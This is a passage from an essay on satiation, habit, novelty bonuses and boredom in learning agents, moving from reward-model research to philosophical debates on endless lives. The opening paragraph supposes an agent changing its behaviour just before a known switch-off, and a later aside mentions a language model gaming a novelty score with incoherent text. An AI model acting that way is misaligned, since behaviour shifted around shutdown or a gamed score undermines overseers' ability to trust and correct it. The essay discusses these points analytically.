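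Satiation also affects how an agent spends a fixed budget over its life. With no time discounting, the agent does best by consuming the same amount in every period except the first and the last, when it consumes more. In the first period it is not yet satiated, and in the last its consumption cannot reduce any later enjoyment. An agent that knew when it would be switched off would therefore have a reason to change its behaviour just beforehand.

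Baucells and Sarin then add habit, which can undo the effect of satiation. Consumption gradually raises a reference level, and only consumption above that level brings positive utility. In their example with three equally good options, an agent that forms habits very slowly rotates through all three. If it forms them somewhat faster, it does best to pick any two and alternate between only those. If it forms them faster still, it should choose the same option every time, because a second habit would only add the pain of going without that option. They later published the combined model as *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010).

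If outcomes regain their value after a rest, an agent has to plan ahead to do best. In another of Baucells and Sarin's examples, an agent chooses between A and B for ten periods, and only A causes satiation and habit. If the agent always takes whichever is worth more at the moment, it chooses A every time and gets a total utility of 3.91. The best plan gets 4.16. It switches to B in period two, even though B is then worth 0.29 and A is worth 0.42, because the rest raises A's value in period three from 0.39 to 0.54. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, alternating between A and B ranks fourth, with a total utility of 4.12, and choosing A every time ranks 88th.

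Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, turn this into a learning problem for services that recommend music, news or restaurants. Their stock builds up and drains in the same way, but they subtract it instead of dividing by it. An item with base value b gives a reward of b − λ × stock, where λ sets how strongly satiation reduces the reward. With a halving stock and λ = 5, repeating the song worth 10 yields 5 in the long run, and the rotation yields 8.29.

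Subtraction penalizes weak items more than division does. If the agent kept repeating a song worth 4, each play would give a reward of −1 under subtraction and 2 under division. Liu and colleagues point out that a negative reward can make sense here, since it represents a recommendation that is worse than none.

They prove that if all items have the same base value and satiate and recover at the same rates, taking the best available item each time is optimal and produces a fixed rotation. If the items differ, waiting a little longer before taking the best one can increase the total reward, and finding the optimal sequence takes much more computation. With five items, an exact plan for 30 periods took 1,610 seconds, while planning at most 15 periods at a time took under two seconds and achieved a similar total. An agent with a recovery discount may therefore get most of the benefit of planning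 by looking only a short way ahead, at least in problems of this size.

The program must also learn how quickly each listener tires and recovers, and it cannot reset a listener. In Liu and colleagues' solution, the program plays each item many times in a row, estimates the rates from the decline, and plans with those estimates. They prove that the average loss per period, compared with a planner that knows the true rates and looks equally far ahead, shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (2025) presents a related model, with habituation and recovery, for programs that share out a limited resource.

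In Liu and colleagues' model, each item has a separate stock. They mention this as a limitation, because a diner who is sick of pizza after too many trips to one pizzeria will probably avoid another pizzeria too.

### Discounts by similarity

Submodular functions can handle the second pizzeria. A set function F gives a value to every collection of outcomes. It is submodular if, whenever collection A is part of a larger collection B, and x is an outcome outside both,

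F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B)

In words, an outcome never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it.

For example, suppose a drone photographs a straight road, each picture covers 100 metres, and F is the length of road shown in at least one picture. The first picture adds 100. A second picture adds nothing if taken from the same spot, 30 if taken 30 metres further on, and 100 if taken 100 metres further on. The overlap determines how similar two pictures are, so nobody has to sort them into types. A picture taken 60 metres along adds 60 if the drone has only the first picture, but 30 if it also has the one from 30 metres.

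*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, a survey by Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), gives more examples of submodular functions, including the value of a set of depots when each client uses whichever depot serves it best. A new depot next to an old one adds little. The survey also lists ways to build submodular functions from simpler ones. A weighted sum of submodular functions is submodular. Applying a rising curve that never steepens, such as a square root, to a submodular function also gives a submodular function, provided the original never falls as outcomes are added. The count discounts above are therefore submodular, since each type's count passes through its own flattening curve. The Saturation View, a theory of what makes a whole world good, also uses a curve that flattens, in its case towards a ceiling.

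A submodular utility function can't represent cases in which one outcome makes another more valuable. The second half of a detective novel is worth more to someone who has read the first half, and a piano piece may be worth more on the hundredth attempt than on the second. The definition also doesn't specify how similar two outcomes are. For places along a road, geometry determines the similarities, but for songs or friendships someone has to choose them.

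Diminishing returns make good choices easy to find for an agent that can pick any k items from a list. If F never falls as items are added, repeatedly taking the item with the highest marginal value gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. The guarantee improves if F has low curvature. Curvature is the largest share of its value on its own that an item can lose when the other items are already chosen. It is 0 when the items' values add up and 1 when some item can become worthless, as a duplicate photograph does.

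### Submodular reinforcement learning

An agent that moves through the world cannot pick from a list, because each step determines what it can reach next. Prajapat and colleagues combined submodular rewards with reinforcement learning to deal with this. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and F scores the whole path that results. Their learning program, SubPO, works as follows:

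1. It follows the current policy through many trial runs.
2. At each step of a run it calculates the marginal value of the new location, given the path so far.
3. For each action, it adds up the marginal values that came afterwards, and usually subtracts a baseline so that chance differences between runs matter less.
4. It makes actions with high sums more likely, and starts again.

An ordinary program of this type follows the same steps with plain rewards. The repetition discount changes only step 2, where the agent gets little or no reward for a location it has already covered.

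Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible value in every problem of this kind, even when the agent's actions always have predictable results. The proof shows that any method that reliably solved the learning problem would also solve submodular orienteering, a known hard problem in which a traveller with a limited distance wants the route with the highest submodular value.

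Guarantees are possible in special cases. If the agent can get from any location to almost any other in a single step, with only a small chance of ending up elsewhere, a suitable version of the method reaches 63 percent of the best value, and simpler versions reach half. In other settings, SubPO's guarantee is 1 minus the curvature, which is too weak for a long-lived agent to rely on. Under the 0.9 rule, a tenth play keeps 39 percent of the value of the first, so the guarantee for a ten-period life is 39 percent. For a hundred periods it is 0.003 percent. The actual result may be far better, since an agent that can play any song at any time achieves the best value by always choosing the song with the highest marginal value.

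Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with a program that added up the value of each location separately, so that revisits counted in full. One task simulated a drone surveying gorilla nests in the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary. The additive program found an area with many nests and stayed there, while SubPO learned to cover other areas too. In another task, a simulated racing car received reward for the track its camera saw over 700 steps. The additive car stopped near the start and kept looking at the same stretch, while the SubPO car learned to drive a track with 13 turns. A simulated four-legged robot also stood still under the additive program and explored under SubPO.

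These results illustrate the fear that an agent without a repetition discount will find the best thing and do it forever. But the additive reward encouraged that behaviour by rewarding the drone repeatedly for land it had already surveyed. Prajapat and colleagues also acknowledge that other rewards could have taught the car to drive without a submodular function. The experiments show that agents can learn from discounted rewards in fairly complex surroundings, but they don't show that a repetition discount is the only way to keep agents from getting stuck.

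*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) tries to improve SubPO by discarding the locations in each run that add least to the others and learning from the rest. A four-legged robot covered 2,636 units of ground with this pruning and 2,612 with SubPO, a gain of less than 1 percent. In a test on a network, pruning raised the score by 9 percent when each node counted only once and by 42 percent when repeat visits counted in full, so it may help for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns.

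Some submodular rewards don't discount repetition. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), a team of drones earns credit at each step for the number of different objects it has in view, and its total reward is the sum of these scores. If two drones see the same object at the same step, it counts once, but a single drone can hover over that object for a thousand steps and receive full credit each time.

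### Why the agent must remember its past

With additive rewards, an agent needs to know only where it is and how much time remains. Under a repetition discount, two agents in the same place with different pasts may have different best actions. Suppose there are 20 outcomes and the agent may have had each of them between 0 and 9 times. Each outcome then has ten possible counts, and together they have

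10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10²⁰

possible combinations. A planner that works out the best action for every situation must do so 10²⁰ times for each place the agent could be. At a billion combinations per second, it would need more than 3,000 years just to list them for one place. Storing the agent's own record is trivial, since it consists of 20 digits. The cost lies in working out what to do for every record the agent might have.

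In a fully predictable world, the agent can plan where it will be at each step, so it does not need to remember where it has been. Chance events can disrupt that plan. In one of Prajapat and colleagues' tasks, an agent collects a set number of each of several fruits, but a tenth of its moves go astray, so it needs to know what it has picked up so far. They tested SubPO with and without access to the history. The version with history did slightly better at collecting fruit, and in a building with two rooms it learned to explore both, while the other version mostly stayed on one side. On several other tasks, the version without history did about as well and learned from fewer trials.

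An agent can also ignore differences between histories that do not affect its preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* describes the general method, which is to treat two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same place and the agent would rank all its future plans identically after either. Ten plays drawn from three songs can form 59,049 sequences, but a count discount depends only on how many times each song was played, which leaves 66 cases. With recovery, the order matters again, though a single stock for each song still summarises everything relevant. With a similarity discount, there may be no short summary of the history.

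Recovery also makes the distant past less important. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, study drones that monitor traffic. When a drone observes a road, the value of observing it again drops to zero and then recovers as the information goes out of date. After ℓ steps the value is back to 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its maximum, where β is the speed of recovery. They ask how much a planner loses if it remembers only the last m steps. The answer depends on the largest share of an observation's value that forgotten visits could take away, which in this model is

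c_m = e^(−β(m+1))

Suppose the missing value halves with every step. A drone that remembers three steps then has c₃ = 1/16, and its plan achieves at least 15/16, or about 94 percent, of what perfect memory could achieve. With 20 locations, the planner has to consider 160,000 combinations of the current location and the last three. If the discount is permanent, c_m is 1 for any memory shorter than the whole run, and the guarantee falls to zero.

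For teams, Zolfimoselo and colleagues' method plans for one drone at a time and keeps the earlier drones' policies fixed, which lowers the guarantee to about half. In simulations with 20 drones on a grid of roads, remembering more steps helped most when recovery was slow, but it took more computing time. With equal computing time, the method matched SubPO for teams of up to six and beat it for teams of ten or more. With twenty times as much computing time, SubPO scored up to 6 percent higher than the method for teams of up to 15, but still scored lower for teams of 30.

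*Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) reduces the need for memory without assuming recovery or low curvature. Earlier methods could guarantee only a share of the best possible value that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. The new method's guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ignoring constant factors, it is about a tenth for a thousand steps and a thirtieth for a billion. Each decision depends on a small number of selected moments from the agent's past, and that number also grows only logarithmically. Computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, though a faster version exists with a weaker guarantee. In theory, this is a large improvement for long-lived agents, but the guarantee is still weak for an agent that expects to live for a billion steps.

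The formula therefore determines both what the agent values over a long life and how hard it is for the agent to plan how to achieve it.

| | By count | With recovery | By similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling** | Yes with 0.9^(k−1), unless new types keep appearing; none with 1/k | None, since every period can bring more | Yes if there is a limited amount to cover and nothing recovers |
| **Recovery** | None | Complete after a long enough break | Only if the function includes the time since earlier visits |
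| **Memory** | One count for each type | One stock for each type; distant events hardly matter | Possibly the whole history |
| **Planning cost** | Low if every outcome is always available: take the highest marginal value | High for exact plans; short plans did almost as well in tests | High: no efficient method guarantees a fixed share of the best value in every case |

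## The view that fading pleasure is an aid to learning

The formulas for a repetition discount don't settle whether an agent should have one. People's enjoyment of repeated rewards may fade because of how animals learn, so it may not justify giving an agent a discount. On this view, pleasure guides an animal towards better outcomes. When the animal finds more food than it expected, a burst of pleasure makes it likely to return. By the hundredth visit it knows what to expect, and if each visit still felt like the first, it might never look for anything better. Pleasure should therefore fade as the animal learns what to expect, even if the food is as nourishing as ever.

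### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

Dubey and colleagues make this argument with two kinds of reward. The objective reward measures what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The subjective reward is the number the agent learns from. The two can differ because an objective reward is often too rare to learn from quickly. For example, a robot that gets a point only for finding an exit learns nothing until it happens to find one. The designer can try many subjective rewards and keep the one that leads the agent to the most objective reward over its life. For people, evolution takes the designer's place, and pleasure is part of the subjective reward.

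In the simulations, the objective reward is additive, so food is worth as much on the thousandth visit as on the first. Some agents' subjective reward from the food still falls almost to zero, so pleasure can fade while worth stays constant. But the researchers chose the additive objective themselves, so their results cannot show that human pleasures keep their worth. A designer who wanted variety could have chosen an objective reward that falls with repetition.

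Some pleasures fade because the thing enjoyed really has become worth less. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents whose reward is the reduction of a bodily need, such as thirst. A drink is worth less to such an agent when it has just had one, because its body is already closer to the right level of water. The drink's worth returns as the agent gets thirsty again, and doesn't depend on how many drinks the agent has had in its life.

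### How the simulated agents worked

Dubey and colleagues' agents had a subjective reward with three parts:

f = w₁·Objective + w₂·Expect + w₃·Compare

The weights run from 0 to 1. Objective is r, the reward the agent has just received. Expect is r − Q, where Q is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of the action it took. Compare is r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets.

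Only Expect resembles a repetition discount, because it shrinks as the agent gets used to the food. On the first visit, Q is 0 and Expect is 1. If the agent stays there with Expect as its only reward, at full weight, Q rises to 0.99 and Expect falls to 0.01. Compare does not fade, so with an aspiration level of 0.9 the food brings 0.1 on every visit.

The agents moved around a gridworld, a simulated floor of 7 by 7 squares with some walls. One square held food, two held poison worth −1, and two were sinkholes that were hard to leave. An agent usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes moved at random. In the simplest version, it could stay on the food after reaching it. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights and a range of aspiration levels in 100 layouts. The table gives the average objective reward of the best agent of each kind.

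| Parts of the agent's reward | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Agent restarts at a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Expect only | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Compare only | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |
| Expect and Compare | 2,067 | 757 | 2,846 |

### What adaptation added

In the simplest world, comparison accounts for nearly all the gain. The agent that only adapts scored 125 more than the standard agent, but this could be chance, because both agents' scores had standard deviations of about 600 across layouts. Adding Expect to Objective gave a score of 1,322, the same as Objective alone, and adding it to Compare lowered the average slightly.

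Dubey and colleagues use a corridor of four squares, with food at the far end, to show why comparison helps. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 from every empty square. Its estimate for a visited square soon falls below 0, the initial estimate for a new square, so it keeps moving until it reaches the food. The standard and adapting agents get 0 from empty squares, so until they find the food, they have no reason to prefer new squares to old ones, and they wander.

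Adaptation is more useful when the food moves. Suppose each agent has stayed on the food until its estimate of the square's value has settled, at 100 for the standard agent, 5 for the comparing agent, and 1.04 for the agent that compares and adapts. If the food then disappears, the standard agent's estimate falls by only a tenth of a percent per step at a learning rate of 0.1, so it stays on the empty square for a long time. The agent that compares and adapts receives a reward of −1.99 on its first step without food. That cuts its estimate by about a fifth, and it soon leaves.

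*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) tested the same kinds of reward in similar gridworlds, with 300 runs for each. When the food stayed in one place, the standard agent scored an average of 1,859, the adapting agent 1,973 and the comparing agent 2,272. When the food moved, the averages were 1,587, 2,371 and 4,171 respectively. Adaptation alone raised the score by half in the changing world, but adding it to comparison raised the score by less than 1 percent. An agent that adapts is quicker to abandon a source of reward that has disappeared, but comparing rewards with a fixed target gives most of the same benefit without any fading.

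### When comparison does harm

The comparing agents needed a well-chosen aspiration level. If the level is far too high, every square looks bad and the agent may learn a poor route. If the level is −0.1, an empty square brings a reward of 0.1, and the agent will probably never find the food.

In a larger world of 13 by 13 squares with sparse rewards, even the best fixed level caused problems. In one version, the agent returned to its starting area after each meal. It passed through the starting squares so often that its estimates of their value fell, and it began to avoid the food because eating led back there. From a square next to the food, it had learned to take three steps instead of one. Adaptation corrected this, because an agent that expects a bad result and gets 0 registers a gain. When the agent restarted at random squares instead, adding Expect to Compare raised the average from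 103 to 130. Adaptation helped here mainly by keeping the agent from becoming too pessimistic about dull squares, rather than by making it tire of good ones.

Dubey and colleagues also tested comparison on bandit problems with ten arms, the best of which paid 1 on average. When the other arms averaged between −1 and 0.9, the comparing agent collected a total of 4,649 over 5,000 pulls and the standard agent 4,384. When the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, comparison brought no benefit, with the comparing agent collecting 4,786 and the standard agent 4,792. The comparing agent's subjective reward was also much lower throughout. They treat subjective reward as a rough stand-in for happiness and liken this result to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options end up dissatisfied without gaining anything.

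When the arms' payoffs drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration level did worse (30,880) than one with no aspiration level (32,220). An agent whose aspiration level rose at every step did best (34,609), though its subjective reward kept falling as its objective reward grew.

In the first of these bandit problems, a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) beat every comparing agent, with a score of 4,876. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's estimated value, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often. Agents can therefore explore well without the reward itself fading. The comparing agents did better than UCB only after the researchers shuffled the arms halfway through a run, which standard UCB is not designed to handle.

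### Novelty bonuses

UCB's allowance is one example of a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar things. A common version adds a reward proportional to 1/√n on the nth encounter. The bonus shrinks because the agent has less left to learn. If outcomes are noisy, four times as many trials halve the likely error in their average, and the bonus halves too. A constant bonus would keep steering the agent towards options it already knew were worse.

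Suppose an agent chooses among three songs worth 10, 9 and 8, adds a bonus of 10/√n to the nth play of each, and always picks the highest total. In a billion plays, it picks the second song 99 times, the third 24 times, and the first every other time. Under the 1/k repetition discount, it would divide the plays in the ratio 10 to 9 to 8.

A preference for variety can also lead an agent away from useful knowledge. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so watching it teaches nothing. They prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, an agent that maximizes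 a standard count-based bonus always chooses the display.

Human satiation differs from most novelty bonuses because it wears off. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which trains agents to explore software, requires that a visited state never count as novel again. Otherwise an agent could collect reward by cycling through a few familiar states. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward closer to human satiation in a small world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent's need for new views grew over time and fell when it saw one. The agent learned the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster, compared with 17 of 20 under a plain novelty bonus. This is one design in one kind of task, but it counts against the idea that satiation with recovery is an especially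 good way to explore.

Researchers now use novelty bonuses to train language models, partly because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. To prevent this, *ExTra* (2026) gives the bonus only for correct answers.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, do the same but also keep the bonus away from the model they want to use. They train an "explorer" model with the bonus and select its best correct solutions. A separate "student" model learns from these solutions and then trains on correctness alone. They repeat this for four rounds, lowering the weight of the bonus from 0.75 to 0.25. On five sets of mathematics problems, a small model trained this way averaged 51.8 percent,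 compared with 45.6 percent for ordinary training and 45.1 percent when the bonus was added directly. The bonus therefore helped in these tests only when it was confined to the explorer. Adding it directly also pushed models below their starting level on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

### Does an efficient explorer get bored?

*In Praise of Boredom*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), argues that boredom is only one way to explore and not the most efficient. His example is an agent whose sole goal is to make paperclips. It would put a lot of effort into finding better methods at first, then less and less as improvements became harder to find. Eventually it would spend nearly all its time repeating the best method it knew.

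Critics reply that boredom approximates the best way of exploring, so a more intelligent agent would have a better form of boredom rather than none. They can also point to worlds that keep changing. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) cites David Abel and colleagues' definition of continual reinforcement learning as problems in which the "best agents never stop learning". According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), an agent with limited computing power may need to keep adapting even in an unchanging world.

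Yudkowsky's claim holds up well in an unchanging world. Suppose an agent has a billion periods to live, a single hearing reveals what a song is worth, and each new song is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Once the agent has a very good song, trying another costs it about 5 on average. But a better song would pay off in every remaining period. If the best song so far falls short of 10 by d, the expected gain from one more trial is

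1,000,000,000 × d²/20

This exceeds 5 until d falls to about 0.0003. Finding a song that good takes about 32,000 trials on average, or 0.003 percent of the agent's life. The agent then plays that song for the rest of its life. If it lived a hundred times longer, it would try only ten times as many songs.

When outcomes are noisy, exploration never ends, but it becomes very rare. Under UCB, an option worth 1 less than the best gets about 28 tries in the first million periods and only about 14 more by the billionth.

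Even an agent whose reward fades can end up repeating itself. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose its goals by expected prediction error, which is V − V̂, the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's estimate of it. Once the agent has learned the way through a maze, the difference is zero and it moves on. Gershman links this to hedonic adaptation. But an agent that cared only about prediction error would ignore outcomes it knew to be good, so Gershman also considers a mixture:

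V − (1 − α)V̂

With α = 0.1, a goal worth 10 has a pull of 10 when the agent's estimate is 0, and a pull of 1 once the estimate is correct. While there are new goals to learn, the agent prefers them. When nothing is left to learn, every goal has a tenth of its original pull, so the goals rank as they did originally and the agent returns to the best one. Gershman has not yet turned the proposal into a working program.

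The critics are right that an agent should keep exploring in a changing world, though it may need to do so only rarely. Suppose its favourite song is worth 10 and the alternative 8, but about once in 10,000 periods the alternative improves to 11. The agent can discover the improvement only by playing the alternative. If it checks every T periods, it loses an average of 2/T per period by playing the worse song. It also notices an improvement T/2 periods late on average and loses 1 in each of those periods, which adds T/20,000 per period. The total loss is smallest when T is 200, so the agent should play its favourite 199 times out of 200 until it finds that the alternative has improved. If the world changed a hundred times more slowly, it should check only once in 2,000 periods.

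In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) applies similar reasoning to household robots. The robot keeps receiving a small novelty bonus after it has solved a task, because a faster method may exist and its surroundings may change. Yardımcı sets the total bonus at about a tenth of the reward for one success. In the first pair of simulated training runs, the bonus did not improve performance on tasks that the robot could not already do.

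An agent that checks once in 200 periods does not behave much like a bored person. People can tire of a favourite song after a few plays in a row, whether or not anything better is likely to have appeared. The efficient agent's schedule depends on how fast the world changes and how much reward it loses by checking, not on how many times it has already played the song. Its utility is additive throughout, and it explores because information can raise its future rewards, so a designer does not need a repetition discount to make it explore. Fading rewards may still be an easy substitute for agents too simple to plan their exploration, like those in the gridworlds.

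If boredom were only a tool for exploration, a long-lived agent with a better tool could do without it. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but he thinks they now value novelty for its own sake.

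## The view that variety is part of a good life

Yudkowsky compares people's love of novelty for its own sake with sexual desire. Evolution gave people a taste for sex because it leads to children, but they still enjoy it when they use birth control. If he is right, an agent that explores more efficiently than any human could still lack something people care about.

He ranks boredom among the three most important human qualities, alongside sympathy and consciousness. But he does not want people to tire of everything, and he accepts that breathing and thinking can go on in the same way forever. He thinks people want a "steady trickle" of novelty at a middle level, in things like games and works of art. He counts an activity as new roughly when people can still learn something from it.

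In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It replays one optimized experience until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends, but it does neither. Yudkowsky also calls that future repetitive, even though the mind constantly feels that its experiences are new. A hedonist, who thinks only the quality of experience matters, would disagree with him about both minds.

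He also denies that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice its mistake and start to value variety. The agent would judge any change to its utility function by the utility function it already has, which does not penalize repetition.

A fixed bonus for novelty can make an agent seek only familiar experiences or only new ones. Suppose an agent's favourite song is worth 10, the most any song can be worth, and an unheard song is worth 5 on average. The agent also gets a fixed bonus for each first hearing. If the bonus is 4, a new song brings 9 on average, so the agent plays its favourite forever. If the bonus is 6, a new song brings 11, so the agent never plays anything twice. To get a mixture, the designer has to make the bonus shrink after recent novelty and then recover. Yudkowsky thinks an agent can have too much novelty. He imagines aliens who get bored far more easily than people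 do and never play one game long enough to get good at it.

### Replies by Grace and Hanson

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that a designer would so easily leave boredom out of an AI's values. In the usual examples, someone writes a list of human values by hand and omits a whole item. Grace expects a system that learned values from examples to make smaller errors. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a modern machine learning system is more likely to produce something that looks very much like a face. Grace adds that people could correct the remaining errors over time, unless the AI took over the world suddenly.

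Grace's reply is a good answer to the worry about leaving boredom out altogether, but it is less reassuring about the strength of the discount. Suppose each repeat should be worth 0.8 of the previous one. If the system learns 0.9 instead, the agent still varies its songs, but if it learns 0.999999, the agent plays one song for seven months before trying the second. The system would also have to learn the right figure from human lives, none of which has lasted much more than a century. The reply is about how hard it is to specify human values, so it leaves open whether the endlessly repeated experience would be bad.

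The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Many people seem happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years, as long as they keep getting money and status. Hanson thinks that when they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it for the status and not for anything they might learn. One answer to Hanson is that these lives are more varied than they look, since the same people don't eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema.

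That answer shows that people want some variety, but not that they want a constant supply of new things to learn. Someone who rotates thirty familiar dinners has a varied diet with nothing new in it. A discount with recovery would be enough to produce that behaviour, and Yudkowsky would presumably find a life of only such rotations dull.

### Would an endless life run out of things to want?

Philosophers were debating very long lives decades before Yudkowsky wrote. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published an essay on a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought she was bored because everything that could make sense to a person of her character had already happened to her. He expected the same to happen to anyone who lived long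 enough.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A categorical desire, such as wanting to raise a child or see the world, gives a person a reason to stay alive. A conditional desire, such as wanting to eat when hungry, matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

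1. A person can exhaust any categorical desire in a finite time.
2. Only a finite number of such desires are open to a person.
3. Someone who lives forever will therefore run out of them.
4. A person who has none left becomes permanently and intolerably bored, and has no reason to go on living.

The first two steps have the same structure as a count discount with a ceiling. Under the 0.9 rule, an agent with only three songs soon has almost nothing left to gain, however long it lives.

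Aaron Smuts objects that people acquire new desires as they lose old ones. An endless life could consist of overlapping interests, as ordinary lives do, just as an agent that keeps finding good new songs has no ceiling on its utility. Williams limits this process by requiring that the person who lives forever remain the same person, and that their future life offer something to the desires they have now. Smuts takes this to mean that a person's desires could never change, which would be absurd. Gorman more plausibly reads it as a limit on what a given person can come to want, which would help explain why the supply of desires might be finite.

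Other critics deny that every desire can be exhausted. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and mentions love, friendship and self-improvement as other possible cases. New diseases to cure and new novels to read also keep appearing. These examples involve a lasting desire with changing objects, so they do not show that anyone could want exactly the same thing forever.

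The philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that some pleasures are worth repeating. His 1994 paper *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, which Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarizes, distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A person who visits a famous tower only to have been there has no reason to go back, but good food and music can please many times if the person spaces them out. In Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014), Fischer adds sex, prayer and meditation to the list. He also sees no reason why a novelist who takes enough breaks would stop finding writing a challenge, even after a billion years.

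In the formulas' terms, Fischer relies on recovery, which lets an agent that rotates a few songs keep gaining utility for as long as it lives. The experiments on satiation only partly support him, since weekly breaks kept people from tiring of one pasta dish but not of another. Nobody knows whether spacing out a pleasure would keep it enjoyable for centuries.

Williams could also reply that many repeatable pleasures satisfy only conditional desires. The philosopher Corliss Lamont wrote in 1965 that he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. But people drink water because they get thirsty, and few would want to stay alive to be thirsty again. Fischer's case is stronger for music, because someone might well want to live longer to hear more of it.

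Some of the later debate concerns what kind of boredom would make a life not worth living. Williams demands something that would make boredom "unthinkable". Fischer replies that nobody asks this of an ordinary life, which can be well worth living despite some dull stretches. Gorman defends Williams, arguing that he was worried about permanently having nothing left to pursue, not about dull stretches. Jeremy Wisnewski distinguishes two kinds of boredom and suggests that exhausted desires can revive, which Burley (2009) disputes.

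Gorman takes a middle position, arguing that some people may have a psychology that would let them enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. A designer who could choose an artificial agent's psychology might not have to make that bet.

Even if Williams is right about endless lives, his argument may not apply to very long ones. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that a person immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before dying in an accident. Someone with 600 projects that each took ten years would probably die before finishing them.

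Williams and Fischer mainly disagree about whether a very long-lived person would get bored. A repetition discount on value also raises the question of whether a repeated life lacks anything if the person never gets bored. Williams suggests that it does when he calls this boredom "almost perceptual in character", meaning that a bored person is registering something poor in their relation to the world around them. If so, taking away the boredom would leave that problem in place. Sternberg, who hosts the podcast *Mortality Matters*, finds a hint of the opposite view in Fischer, that repetition cannot use up the value of anything good in itself.

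### One perfect experience, repeated without boredom

In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a person who can live for an extraordinarily long time. They could relive the single best possible experience endlessly without ever getting bored, or they could have a wide variety of wonderful experiences. MacAskill thinks that most people would clearly choose the varied life, and that they therefore value variety for itself.

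With additive utility over pleasure, choosing variety over repeating the best experience is a mistake, because every hour spent on a lesser experience could have been spent on the best one. MacAskill considers this objection in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*. A person in the middle of a lesser experience might ask why they did not get the best one instead. He answers that the person's life as a whole is richer and better, even though some of its moments are worse.

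This will not persuade someone who believes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, since it assumes what they deny. But it shows that, on the variety view, the extra value belongs to the pattern of the life, whether or not the person feels it at any particular moment.

The choice is also weak evidence of how much people value variety. Suppose the best experience is worth 10 and the varied ones average 9.99. Choosing variety then reduces total enjoyment by a thousandth, and many people might accept that even if they only mildly prefer variety. They might refuse if the varied experiences averaged 5. A designer setting a discount rate would need to know how low the average could fall before people stopped choosing variety.

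People might also reject the repeated experience because it lacks growth, lasting relationships and memory, as well as variety. A short experience has no room for a friendship that deepens over years or a project that takes a decade. An exact repeat also can't include a memory of the earlier ones, since the memory would make it different.

A fairer comparison would be between the best possible century, repeated many times, and a series of different centuries that are almost as good. Each century could contain friendships, setbacks and finished work. Some people who reject the repeated moment might accept the repeated century, which would mean that much of their objection was to how little a moment can contain.

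### Can people set boredom aside?

People who are told that they will never be bored may still be unable to imagine it. O'Brien's participants, who were given no such instruction, expected repeats to be duller than they turned out to be. The same expectation may influence people even when they are told that repeats will not be duller.

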